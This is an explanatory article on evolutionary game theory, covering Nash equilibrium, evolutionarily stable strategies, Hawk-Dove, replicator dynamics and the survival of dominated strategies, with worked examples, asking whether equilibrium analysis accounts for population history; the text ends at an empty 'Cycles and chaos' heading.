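# Evolutionary game theory and whether equilibrium analysis accounts for the evolutionary history of agents

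## Games, payoffs and what "history" can mean

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations in which strategies spread or shrink according to how well they do against the strategies already present. It grew out of game theory, which deals with decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, such as bids in an auction. Mathematicians developed game theory in the 1940s and early 1950s. Biologists adapted it in the 1970s to explain how animals fight, and economists and philosophers later used the biologists' version to study customs and norms. In these models, "evolution" often means a change in beliefs and norms over time rather than genetic change (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Evolutionary Game Theory*, 2002).

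Classical game theory centers on equilibrium, a state in which no player has a reason to change strategy alone. An analyst can find a game's equilibria without knowing how the players reached them, which makes the method widely applicable. But a critic can object that a stable state may be unreachable from where a population began, or stable only because of preferences that the players' past gave them. Whether this objection succeeds depends on which kind of history the critic means.

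### Games and equilibria

John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) sets out the standard definitions. A game has a set of players, each with a list of strategies and a payoff function that assigns the player a number for every combination of the players' strategies. In standard game theory this number is a utility, which ranks outcomes by the player's preferences, whether those concern money or anything else. A pure strategy is one strategy from the list. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, with the probabilities adding up to one, and its payoff is the probability-weighted average of their payoffs.

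The most famous example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, made up the game for a seminar while on leave at Stanford in the spring of 1950, after a psychologist asked what he was working on (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). Each of two players either cooperates or defects. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

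| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Cooperation is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy yields more whatever the other players do. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any payoffs ranked in the same order produce the same dilemma. For players who meet repeatedly, many writers add the condition that taking turns exploiting each other must yield less than steady cooperation. This condition holds here, since 5 and 0 average 2.5, which is less than 3.

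Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In symbols, a combination s is an equilibrium if pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s; rᵢ) for every player i and every strategy rᵢ, where pᵢ is player i's payoff and (s; rᵢ) is s with player i switched to rᵢ. The equilibrium is strict if every such switch lowers the payoff of the player who makes it, as it does here, where a lone cooperator drops from 1 to 0. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, and that no equilibrium contains a dominated strategy. The definition covers only changes by one player at a time. Two defectors would both gain by switching together, so an equilibrium can be worse for every player than another combination.

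### When there is more than one equilibrium

Defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Many games have several. The economist George Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, moves Rousseau's fable of the stag hunt into a workplace, where the laziest member of a team determines what the whole team produces. With two workers, the payoffs to the row player are these:

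| | Other works hard | Other takes it easy |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 5 | 0 |
| **Low effort** | 3 | 3 |

If both workers work hard, either one would get 3 instead of 5 by slacking off. If both take it easy, either one would get 0 instead of 3 by working hard alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player does best by matching the other. It has two strict equilibria and a mixed one, in which each worker chooses high effort with probability 0.6. High effort then earns 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average, the same as low effort earns for certain. A worker should work hard if they think their partner will do so with probability above 0.6, and take it easy if they think the probability is lower.

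The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of these equilibria will occur, a gap game theorists call the equilibrium selection problem. Two sensible criteria favor different equilibria in the effort game. Payoff dominance favors high effort, which pays both workers more. Risk dominance, a criterion developed by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, favors low effort, which is safer. In a game of this size, the analyst multiplies the losses each player would take by leaving an equilibrium alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. Each worker would lose 2 by leaving high effort and 3 by leaving low effort, so the products are 4 and 9, and low effort is risk dominant.

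Nash's 1951 paper already contains an example of the problem, a game with two pure equilibria, each better for a different player. He remarked only that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of them, and gave no details of the tests. The equilibrium that people seemed to favour is the risk-dominant one, with a product of losses of 30 against 6 for the other.

### What the theory takes as given

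The analyst takes the players, their strategies and their payoffs as given. The definition of equilibrium does not depend on why a worker dislikes exertion or why "high" and "low" are the only options. It also does not depend on what the team did last year, unless the game includes that history. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the field with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), called their theory "thoroughly static" and granted that a dynamic theory would be more complete and therefore preferable.

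A static theory can identify the equilibria where a population might settle without tracing the population's history. When a game has more than one stable equilibrium, however, the one the population reaches can depend on where it started. Explaining how the game's payoffs arose also requires history.

### Two reasons to expect an equilibrium

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash gave two reasons to expect real players to reach an equilibrium. Kuhn and colleagues note that neither appears in anything else he published.

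One answer relies on the players' reasoning. Suppose that rational people who know the whole structure of a game are about to play it once, and that some theory predicts what each of them will do. They can work out the prediction for themselves. If it were not an equilibrium, at least one player who knew it would see a gain in departing from it, and the prediction would fail. A correct prediction must therefore be an equilibrium. Nash described this reading as "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". The argument also requires a unique prediction, as the economist Eric van Damme stressed at the 1994 Nobel seminar on Nash's work. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets that condition, but the effort game has two strict equilibria and meets it only if the players share some further principle for choosing between them.

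Mailath gives the example of two workers. Bruce works hard because he believes everyone else will, and Sheila takes it easy because she believes everyone else will. Each responds sensibly to a belief, and each may know that the other is rational, but they still miss both equilibria because rationality alone does not give them correct beliefs about each other. The best results on what players must know to reach equilibrium, by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger in 1995, assume that the players know one another's conjectures. Mailath thinks this is little better than assuming equilibrium outright, which seems fair for the effort game, where the whole difficulty is knowing what the others expect. Talking beforehand would probably help a small team, but if the players want different equilibria, the talk becomes a bargaining game with its own selection problem.

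Nash's other answer, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation, requires far less of the players. Imagine a large population for each position in the game, say one of buyers and one of sellers. Each time the game is played, one member is drawn at random from each population. The players need not understand the game or reason about anyone else; they only learn from experience how well each strategy pays. Nash then assumed that each strategy is used with a stable average frequency. People who have learned what pays under those frequencies will use only the strategies that pay best, so the frequencies, read as mixed strategies, form an equilibrium. A mixed strategy can then describe a population in which 60 per cent do one thing and 40 per cent another, rather than one person choosing at random.

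The argument relies heavily on the assumption of stable frequencies. It shows that if behaviour settles among people who have learned the payoff of every option, it settles at an equilibrium, but not that behaviour will settle or which equilibrium it will reach. The argument also depends on that learning. Jörgen Weibull, another speaker at the 1994 seminar, pointed out that people who only copy strategies already in use can stay forever at a state that is not an equilibrium. For example, if everyone in a population cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting would bring a higher payoff, but imitators have no defector to copy.

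### From choosers to strategies

The mass-action reading appeared in an unpublished thesis, and biologists arrived at a similar idea independently in the 1970s. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, which is roughly one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Selten and his co-author Peter Hammerstein told the seminar that Maynard Smith and Price were at first unaware of its connection with Nash equilibrium. In a biological model, a strategy is a behavioural programme that an animal or plant inherits, and natural selection takes the place of deliberate choice.

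In evolutionary game theory, the numbers in the payoff table measure fitness instead of utility. Fitness is the expected number of offspring or copies that a strategy leaves, given the population it meets. A spider's way of building webs can spread even if the spider doesn't want offspring. Modellers study the population state, which is the share of the population that uses each strategy at a given moment, rather than a player's decision. They can then write down a rule for how that state changes. The best known rule is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

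Economists use the same models for people who learn. In Mailath's account, these people need to know only what succeeded, not why. They copy what has worked and overlook that everyone else is adjusting too. He concludes that in a range of settings agents eventually play a Nash equilibrium, and that an equilibrium is best understood as the steady state of a community whose members short-sightedly seek better results.

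That is a qualified defence of equilibrium analysis, and it relies on a process that the analysis leaves out. Some researchers hoped at first that evolutionary models would also solve the selection problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a similar problem soon arose in the new theory, which had several competing definitions of evolutionary stability that only imperfectly matched how populations change in the models.

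### Three kinds of past

"History" has meant at least three different things in this discussion. Game theorists have no settled names for them, so the labels below are provisional.

Population history is the sequence of states that a population has passed through. Suppose workers in two large firms pair off at random to play the effort game, and drift towards whatever has been paying better. In one firm, 80 per cent of the workers start out working hard, so high effort earns 4 on average, compared with a guaranteed 3 for low effort, and high effort spreads. In the other, only 30 per cent start out working hard, so high effort earns 1.5 on average and dies out. The game and the workers' preferences are the same in both firms, so an observer who knew only the payoffs could list the possible resting points but could not say which firm would reach which. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the observer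 could predict the outcome without knowing the starting state, because defection pays more at every mixture of the two strategies.

Formative history is the past that gave agents their preferences and available strategies. Suppose that the numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma are sums of money, and that both players have grown up to feel ashamed of exploiting a cooperator. If the shame cancels 3 of the 5 they would gain, defecting against a cooperator is worth 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Mutual cooperation becomes a strict equilibrium alongside mutual defection, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game. An analyst who includes the shame in the payoffs will get the equilibria right. The calculation accounts for the effect of the players' upbringing but doesn't explain the upbringing itself, and the result would be the same if the shame were inherited. How preferences arise is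 a separate question, with its own evolutionary models.

When the same players meet repeatedly, the history of play is the record of their earlier rounds. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran an early experiment in which two people played a Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times and did not always play the single-round equilibrium. The 100 rounds form one long game, in which a strategy is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible sequence of earlier moves. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

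Equilibrium analysis can account for the history of play, because the earlier rounds are part of the strategies the analyst compares. It includes the result of formative history but not the cause. Whether it accounts for population history depends on the game, as the two firms and the Prisoner's Dilemma show.

These answers are easy to confuse, most often in the case of tit-for-tat, because a rule that responds to the past looks like a theory that includes the past. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, two users of tit-for-tat earn 30 each. Against a constant defector, a tit-for-tat user earns 9 (nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the rest), while the defector earns 14. Two constant defectors earn 10 each. If these were the only two rules available, everyone using tit-for-tat would be an equilibrium, because 30 is more than 14, and so would everyone defecting, because 10 is more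 than 9.

In 1981, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton asked separate questions about strategies that respond to earlier rounds. The Ford School's *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation* lists these as robustness (whether a strategy does well against a variety of others), stability (whether it persists once common) and initial viability (whether it can become established). A single tit-for-tat player among constant defectors earns 9, while nearly everyone else earns 10. Tit-for-tat's response to earlier rounds therefore does not explain how it became common.

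## Evolutionarily stable strategies

Maynard Smith and Price were trying to explain why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death when they devised a formal test of whether a strategy would persist once common. Eight years later, Axelrod and Hamilton asked the same question about tit-for-tat.

### Restrained fighting

A male that wins a fight typically gains mates, rank or territory, and so leaves more offspring than the loser. Yet natural selection has not always produced the deadliest possible weapons or a readiness to use them. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) gives examples. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash their antlers together furiously, but hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel to fight.

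The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would injure many animals and endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price doubted this because it relies on selection between groups, which they thought effective only in rather special circumstances. Within a group, an animal that fights without restraint beats restrained opponents and leaves more offspring. They therefore looked for a way restraint could benefit the individual.

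Whether an animal benefits from restraint depends on how the others fight. Maynard Smith (1982), in the *Introduction* to *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, illustrated this kind of dependence with soaring birds. A biologist can explain the shape of their wings from air currents and the properties of feathers, without considering other birds. But explaining how far the birds disperse requires knowing what the others are doing, because they compete for the same mates and food.

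Maynard Smith and Price simulated fights on a computer as a series of alternating moves. At each move an animal could fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. A dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning was worth 60 and a serious injury cost 100, with smaller adjustments for scratches and for time saved. They compared five strategies, running 2,000 contests for each pairing:

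- Hawk always fights dangerously.
- Mouse fights conventionally and flees from danger.
- Bully attacks, but backs down if the opponent keeps fighting back.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless attacked, and then answers in kind.
- Prober-Retaliator does the same, but occasionally tries a dangerous move and continues if the opponent doesn't retaliate.

In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5, while a Mouse averaged 19.5 by running away. In a population of Retaliators, a Hawk averaged −18.1, while a Retaliator averaged 29.0. Restraint backed by retaliation could therefore benefit the individual, so explaining it did not require an appeal to the good of the species. This result depends on the numbers assumed. If a dangerous move injured the opponent 90 per cent of the time, striking first would be advantageous and Hawk would be stable.

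### The definition

The formal definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) compares a resident strategy, which nearly everyone uses, with a rare mutant. Write u(x, y) for the fitness that strategy x earns against strategy y. A resident strategy r is an ESS if it meets two conditions against every possible mutant strategy m:

- Equilibrium condition: u(r, r) ≥ u(m, r).
- Tie-break condition: if u(r, r) = u(m, r), then u(r, m) > u(m, m).

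While mutants are rare, almost every opponent plays the resident strategy r, so a strategy's success depends mainly on how well it does against r. If the mutant does as well against r as r does against itself, the few encounters with other mutants determine which strategy does better.

An equivalent definition makes the rarity explicit. Suppose mutants make up a share ε of the population. The resident's average payoff exceeds the mutant's by

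(1 − ε)[u(r, r) − u(m, r)] + ε[u(r, m) − u(m, m)].

The strategy r is an ESS if this quantity is positive for every ε below some threshold, called the invasion barrier. The two definitions agree because, when ε is small, the first bracket outweighs the second unless the first is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger version of the result, in which the same barrier applies to all mutants.

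The effort game of the previous section has two ESSs with different invasion barriers. A population of hard workers can resist slackers as long as they stay below 40 per cent of the population, while a population of slackers can resist hard workers up to 60 per cent.

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, argued that game theory suits animals better than people in one respect. A game theorist studying people must put money and the risk of death on the same scale, whereas for animals, food and injury can both be measured by their effect on reproduction.

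### Hawk and Dove

The standard teaching example has only two strategies. Maynard Smith named it the Hawk-Dove game while working in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when, as he recalled on Web of Stories, people often talked of hawks and doves. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk escalates until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs C. A Dove retreats if its opponent escalates. Two Hawks have equal chances of winning and of injury, so each averages (V − C)/2, and two Doves share the resource. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs to the row player are:

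| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure strategy is an ESS. A lone Hawk among Doves earns 2 while the Doves earn 1, and a lone Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks lose 1. If a share p of the population plays Hawk, Hawks average −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p and Doves average 1 − p. These are equal when p = 1/2, or V/C in general. Hawks do better than Doves below that share and worse above it.

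To show that the half-and-half mixture is an ESS, take an animal that plays Hawk with probability x against one that plays Hawk with probability y. It earns 1 − y + x(1 − 2y). When y = 1/2, the term containing x disappears, so every mutant earns 1/2 against the resident, exactly what the resident earns against itself. That leaves the tie-break condition. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability q, the resident's advantage over the mutant is

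u(r, m) − u(m, m) = (1/2 − q)(1 − 2q) = 2(1/2 − q)².

The square is positive for every q except 1/2, so the mixture resists every mutant. For example, a resident loses 1/2 on average against a pure Hawk, while a pure Hawk loses 1 against another pure Hawk.

The mixture can describe a population in which half the animals always play Hawk, as in Nash's mass-action reading, or one in which each animal plays Hawk half the time. The average payoff is 1/2 in both cases, although a population of Doves would average 1.

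Mixtures also appear in contests where nobody can get hurt and the animal that displays longer wins. Maynard Smith and Price showed that no fixed waiting time is stable, since a mutant willing to wait slightly longer would win every contest. If the wait cost more than the prize was worth, a mutant that gave up at once would also do better. The ESS is a random waiting time. If the prize is worth v, the cost x that an animal will bear follows the density (1/v)e^(−x/v). Contests should therefore vary greatly in length, and an animal's display should not reveal how long the animal will continue. Maynard Smith thought that a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish agreed rather well with both predictions.

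### When the animals can tell their roles apart

Hawk-Dove also has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one player is a Hawk and the other a Dove. Both are strict because a player who switched alone would do worse: the Hawk's payoff would fall from 2 to 1, and the Dove's from 0 to −1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy wrongly states that the game has no pure equilibria. A single population can't settle at either of them if its members can't tell who should play which role. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) concluded in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that contests between animals in identical positions are likely to have a mixed ESS.

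The analysis changes when the contestants can see a difference between them, such as which one arrived first. Suppose each animal is the early one in half of its contests. When two animals that follow the rule "Hawk if early, Dove if late" meet, the early one earns 2 and the late one earns 0, so each averages 1 over many contests. Against users of this rule, a constant Hawk or a constant Dove averages 1/2, and an animal with the opposite rule averages 0. The rule is therefore an ESS, and by symmetry so is its opposite.

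The half-and-half mixture is no longer stable. A mutant with the early-arrival rule earns 1/2 against the mixture, the same as a resident, but against another mutant it earns 1, while a resident earns only 1/2. Whether a strategy is an ESS therefore depends on which alternatives mutation can supply, and the analyst takes those alternatives as given.

Maynard Smith made the same argument for contests of waiting and cited an experiment by Hans Kummer with hamadryas baboons. Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When he let the second male in, it avoided a fight and left the female with the first. Kummer later reversed the males' roles with another female, and again the first arrival kept her, so differences in strength alone could not explain both outcomes.

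### Between Nash equilibrium and strict equilibrium

Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, because no mutant can earn more against the residents than they earn against one another. If all mutants earn less, the equilibrium is strict and the tie-break condition never comes into play. The ESS therefore lies between the two older concepts:

| Strategy | Nash | ESS | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes |
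| Half Hawk, half Dove | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal mixture in Rock-Paper-Scissors | Yes | No | No |
| A in the game below | Yes | No | No |

The last row comes from Huttegger and Zollman's *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*. Two users of strategy B earn 1 each when they meet, and every other pairing earns nothing. If everyone else uses A, a lone B user also earns nothing, so A is a Nash equilibrium. But once a second B user appears, the two can meet and earn more than the A users, so B spreads.

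In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Each pure strategy loses to another, so none is stable. The only remaining candidate is the equal mixture, which averages 0 against every strategy. A mutant that always plays Rock also earns 0 against the mixture, and 0 against itself. The tie-break condition requires the mixture to earn strictly more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself, so the game has no ESS, and populations playing it can cycle.

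In an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, the mathematician John Haigh proved that games with two strategies always have an ESS, apart from trivial cases, but that games with three may have none. Maynard Smith wrote that every game they had considered as a model of a biological process had at least one ESS. Huttegger and Zollman point out that biologists have since found the Rock-Paper-Scissors structure in the mating behaviour of male side-blotched lizards and in the toxin production of some bacteria.

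Theorists have proposed weaker concepts for such cases. A neutrally stable strategy only has to do at least as well as the mutant in the tie-break, so the equal mixture in Rock-Paper-Scissors qualifies. An evolutionarily stable set is a group of strategies that a population may drift among while still driving out mutants from outside the group. *The Limits of ESS Methodology* (Huttegger and Zollman, 2010) cites Selten's result that in games with distinct roles, such as owner and intruder, an ESS corresponds exactly to a strict Nash equilibrium between the roles.

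### What the test assumes

The standard test assumes a very large population, where chance does not override small differences in fitness. It also assumes that animals meet at random, so residents and mutants are equally likely to meet a mutant. Assortment, in which agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance, can reverse the result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a rare cooperator among defectors normally earns close to 0, but cooperators who met only one another would earn 3 each, while defectors would earn 1.

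Offspring must also resemble their parents, or learners must copy what succeeds, since otherwise a successful strategy would not become more common.

Finally, the residents face only one type of mutant at a time, so the analysis can miss mutants that displace them in combination. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS in their 1973 simulation, but Retaliators and Mice each earn 29.0 against either type, because neither ever starts a dangerous fight. Retaliator therefore fails the tie-break condition in their definition, and Mice can drift into the population. A rare Prober-Retaliator earns 26.9 against Retaliators, less than their 29.0, but it earns 56.7 against Mice. Once Mice exceed about 7 per cent of the population, Prober-Retaliators do better than Retaliators and can replace them.

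### A test without a past

None of these assumptions concerns how the population reached its present state. An analyst tests a strategy using only the payoffs, the alternative strategies and an assumed small share of mutants. The formulas contain no variable for time or the ancestral population. The test starts with nearly everyone already using the strategy, so the result is the same whether the strategy spread from a single mutant or was universal from the beginning, and even if it could never have spread when rare.

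Like Axelrod and Hamilton, Huttegger and Zollman distinguish a trait's persistence, which an ESS addresses, from its origin. In some games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove, a biologist can also use the ESS to predict the outcome without knowing the starting point. Under the replicator dynamics, a population with 90 per cent Hawks and one with 90 per cent Doves will both approach the half-and-half mixture.

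Maynard Smith acknowledged in 1974 that when a game has several ESSs, a population's initial composition determines which one it evolves to. He wrote of the two opposite rules for early and late arrivals, "Whichever is first established will continue indefinitely." As with the two firms in the effort game, only a population's past can explain which rule it has.

Maynard Smith took up the point again in his 1982 book where, as Huttegger and Zollman report, he accepted that biologists must consider "change as well as constancy" when a game has no ESS or more than one. He thought these exceptions were easy to recognise because the analysis would reveal them. Huttegger and Zollman reply that games with several ESSs are presumably common. If they are right, his concession applies to a large part of the subject. A biologist who finds two ESSs knows that history matters, but still has to find out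 what that history was.

### The case for leaving the dynamics out

To model the whole process by which a behaviour evolves, a biologist would need to know how animals inherit it, how often mutations arise, how large the population is and who meets whom. These facts are often hard to obtain. The ESS test is attractive because its conclusions are meant to hold across many different assumptions about them, which Huttegger and Zollman call "dynamics agnosticism".

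*Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker 1978) made a similar case for the ESS, even though it built an explicit model of change. The model required an assumption about how fitness determines population growth. Taylor and Jonker chose exponential growth but noted that other assumptions might lead to different notions of stability. The ESS definition requires no such assumption and is easier to work with, and the games in the biological literature seemed to have enough ESSs to account for what biologists observed. Many of those games had only two strategies, and in two-strategy games an ESS is equivalent to a stable state of Taylor and Jonker's model.

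The mathematics partly supports the promise. An ESS is stable under the replicator dynamics, so a population that starts close enough to it will return to it. Huttegger and Zollman extend this claim to all rules under which fitter strategies grow faster than less fit ones. The extension is easiest to justify for strict equilibria, because the resident strategy near one is fitter than every alternative, so any such rule increases its share.

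Mixtures are less secure. Taylor and Jonker constructed a game in which an equal mixture of three strategies is an ESS and is stable if the population changes continuously. But if generations are separate, each one can overshoot the mixture, and the population may spiral away from it. They also found a stable state that was not an ESS, so looking only for ESSs can miss states where a population might settle. Huttegger and Zollman find that populations in signalling games often end up at such states.

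## Replicator dynamics and other models of change

In 1978, Taylor and Jonker built the model of change now called the replicator dynamics. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund later gave it that name, following Richard Dawkins, and recognised that ecologists and geneticists had studied closely related models much earlier. The economist William Sandholm (2007) tells this history in a survey of the field, also titled *Evolutionary Game Theory*.

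### From growth rates to shares

Suppose nᵢ individuals use strategy i, and each produces copies at a rate equal to its payoff fᵢ in the current population. Their number then grows at the rate dnᵢ/dt = fᵢnᵢ. The whole population grows at the average rate f̄, which is the sum of the payoffs weighted by the strategies' shares. A strategy's share xᵢ rises when its users multiply faster than the population as a whole, so its percentage growth rate is the difference between the two rates:

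dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

This is the replicator equation. Adding the same amount to every payoff makes no difference to it, because fᵢ and f̄ rise together.

With only two strategies, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂), where x is the share using the first strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperators earn 3x and defectors earn 4x + 1, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x), and the share of cooperators falls whenever both strategies are present. In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, the share p of Hawks follows dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so a mixed population gains Hawks when p is below one half and loses them when p is above it.

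For separate generations, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that a reader can work out by hand. A strategy's next share is its current share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff. If 90 per cent of a population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defectors earn 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The average is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89, so the next generation has 0.9 × 2.7/2.89, or 84 per cent, cooperators. Repeating the calculation gives:

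| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 63% | 1.90 | 3.53 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.94 | 2.25 | 1.84 |

By generation 8, fewer than 1 per cent cooperate. The average payoff falls throughout, even though the strategy with the higher payoff always spreads. Selection favours whatever does better than the rest of the population, and here defectors do better by making everyone else worse off.

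### Rest points and equilibria

A population is at a rest point when the share using each strategy is constant. Under the replicator equation, this happens when all the strategies in use earn the same payoff. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no unused strategy would earn more. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a rest point, but some rest points are not Nash equilibria. For example, a population made up only of cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma is at a rest point because there are no defectors to multiply, but it is not an equilibrium because a defector would earn more.

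Such a state is not stable, where "stable" means that a population starting nearby stays nearby. If an unused strategy would earn more than the average, a few newcomers using it would out-earn the average and multiply. A stable rest point must therefore be a Nash equilibrium. However, some Nash equilibria are not stable. In the effort game, the mixture with 60 per cent hard workers is an equilibrium, but if their share rises to 61 per cent, hard work earns slightly more and spreads until everyone works hard.

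The proof that a population returns to an ESS from nearby uses an equivalent definition described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A strategy p is an ESS if it does better against every nearby mixture x than x does against itself, so that u(p, x) > u(x, x). Now take the sum of pᵢ log xᵢ over all the strategies in p, which is largest when the population state x equals p. Under the replicator equation, this sum changes at the rate

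Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = u(p, x) − u(x, x).

Near an ESS that rate is positive, so the sum keeps rising until the population reaches p.

A population can also return to a state that is not an ESS, as Taylor and Jonker found. The following game has this property:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| **B** | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| **C** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Against an equal mixture of the three, every strategy earns 2/3. The mixture earns −4/3 against A, while A earns 0 against itself, so the mixture fails the tie-break condition. Yet a population that starts near the equal mixture spirals back to it. Extra A players do better than average at first, but as they spread, B, which they beat, becomes rarer relative to C, which beats them, and their advantage disappears. The ESS test doesn't detect this stability because it applies to a population in which every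 resident plays the same fixed mixture. In the replicator dynamics, residents play different pure strategies, and their proportions can shift in response to the invader.

### Imitation and other rules

Strategies in this model can also spread by imitation. In a rule that Karl Schlag studied in 1998, people occasionally look at someone else chosen at random. They keep their own strategy if the other person has a lower payoff, and otherwise switch with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Users of i and j meet at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ, so the net flow from j to i is xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ). Adding up these flows over all j gives xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), which is the replicator equation again, so imitation can produce the same path as inheritance.

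Other plausible rules lead to different equations. Under a rule from George Brown and John von Neumann (1950), a person picks a strategy from the full list, whether or not anyone is using it, and may switch if it pays more than the population average. Nash used a closely related rule in his proof that equilibria exist, so theorists call it the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule. With [z]₊ standing for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise, the equation is

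dxᵢ/dt = [fᵢ − f̄]₊ − xᵢ Σₖ [fₖ − f̄]₊.

The Smith rule, which comes from research on road traffic, has people compare the strategy they picked with their own current payoff:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ[fᵢ − fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [fⱼ − fᵢ]₊.

The Smith rule is less demanding, since people often know their own payoff but not the average payoff. Its rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria. In the population of cooperators, anyone who considers defecting sees that it would raise their payoff from 3 to 5, so defection begins to spread at once.

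Under the replicator equation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, however well it would do. Suppose two populations play Rock-Paper-Scissors, and one of them lost Scissors long ago. In that population, Paper beats Rock and takes over. Scissors would now win every contest, but it can't spread because nobody plays it and so nobody can copy it. An analyst who knew only the payoffs could not predict this. In real populations, mutation or experiment may reintroduce a lost strategy, but the replicator equation leaves out both processes.

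### How dominated strategies survive

Like equilibrium analysis, the replicator equation rules out any strategy that another pure strategy dominates, provided both are present at the start. The ratio of their shares changes at a percentage rate equal to the difference between their payoffs, so the dominated strategy's share keeps falling relative to the other's.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, showed that this result depends heavily on the rule. They used a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win and −2 for a loss, which makes populations cycle under both the Smith rule and the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule. They then added a fourth strategy, a "feeble twin" of Scissors, which always earns a fixed amount d less than Scissors, so nobody has a reason to prefer it.

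Under the Smith rule, the twin's share nevertheless keeps returning to at least 10 per cent for d up to 0.31, and to at least 1 per cent for d up to 0.66. The corresponding limits under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule are 0.14 and 0.22. When Scissors does well, so does its twin. A Rock or Paper player who considers the twin may then switch to it because it is an improvement, without checking whether Scissors would be better still. The twin's users later switch to other strategies, but the population never settles, so more players adopt the twin in the next cycle.

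The problem is not confined to these two rules. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that a dominated strategy survives in some game under every rule that meets four conditions:

- Small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in the population's motion.
- Better-paid strategies tend to grow faster.
- The population rests only at Nash equilibria.
- People start using an unused strategy when it is the best available and the population is not at an equilibrium.

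Pure imitation violates the last two conditions, but a small departure from it can be enough for the feeble twin to survive. In one of their examples, it survives when people give the replicator rule a weight of 90 per cent and the Smith rule 10 per cent.

Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that people would avoid a strategy they could see was dominated, but they doubt that people in a large and complicated game know enough to see it. Dominated strategies can also survive when people imitate each other. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) found that they can persist under reasonable imitation rules that favour rare or common strategies. These results depend on the population continuing to change. Under the rules in Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem, a population that stops changing is at a Nash equilibrium, and the dominated strategy disappears.

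### Cycles and chaos

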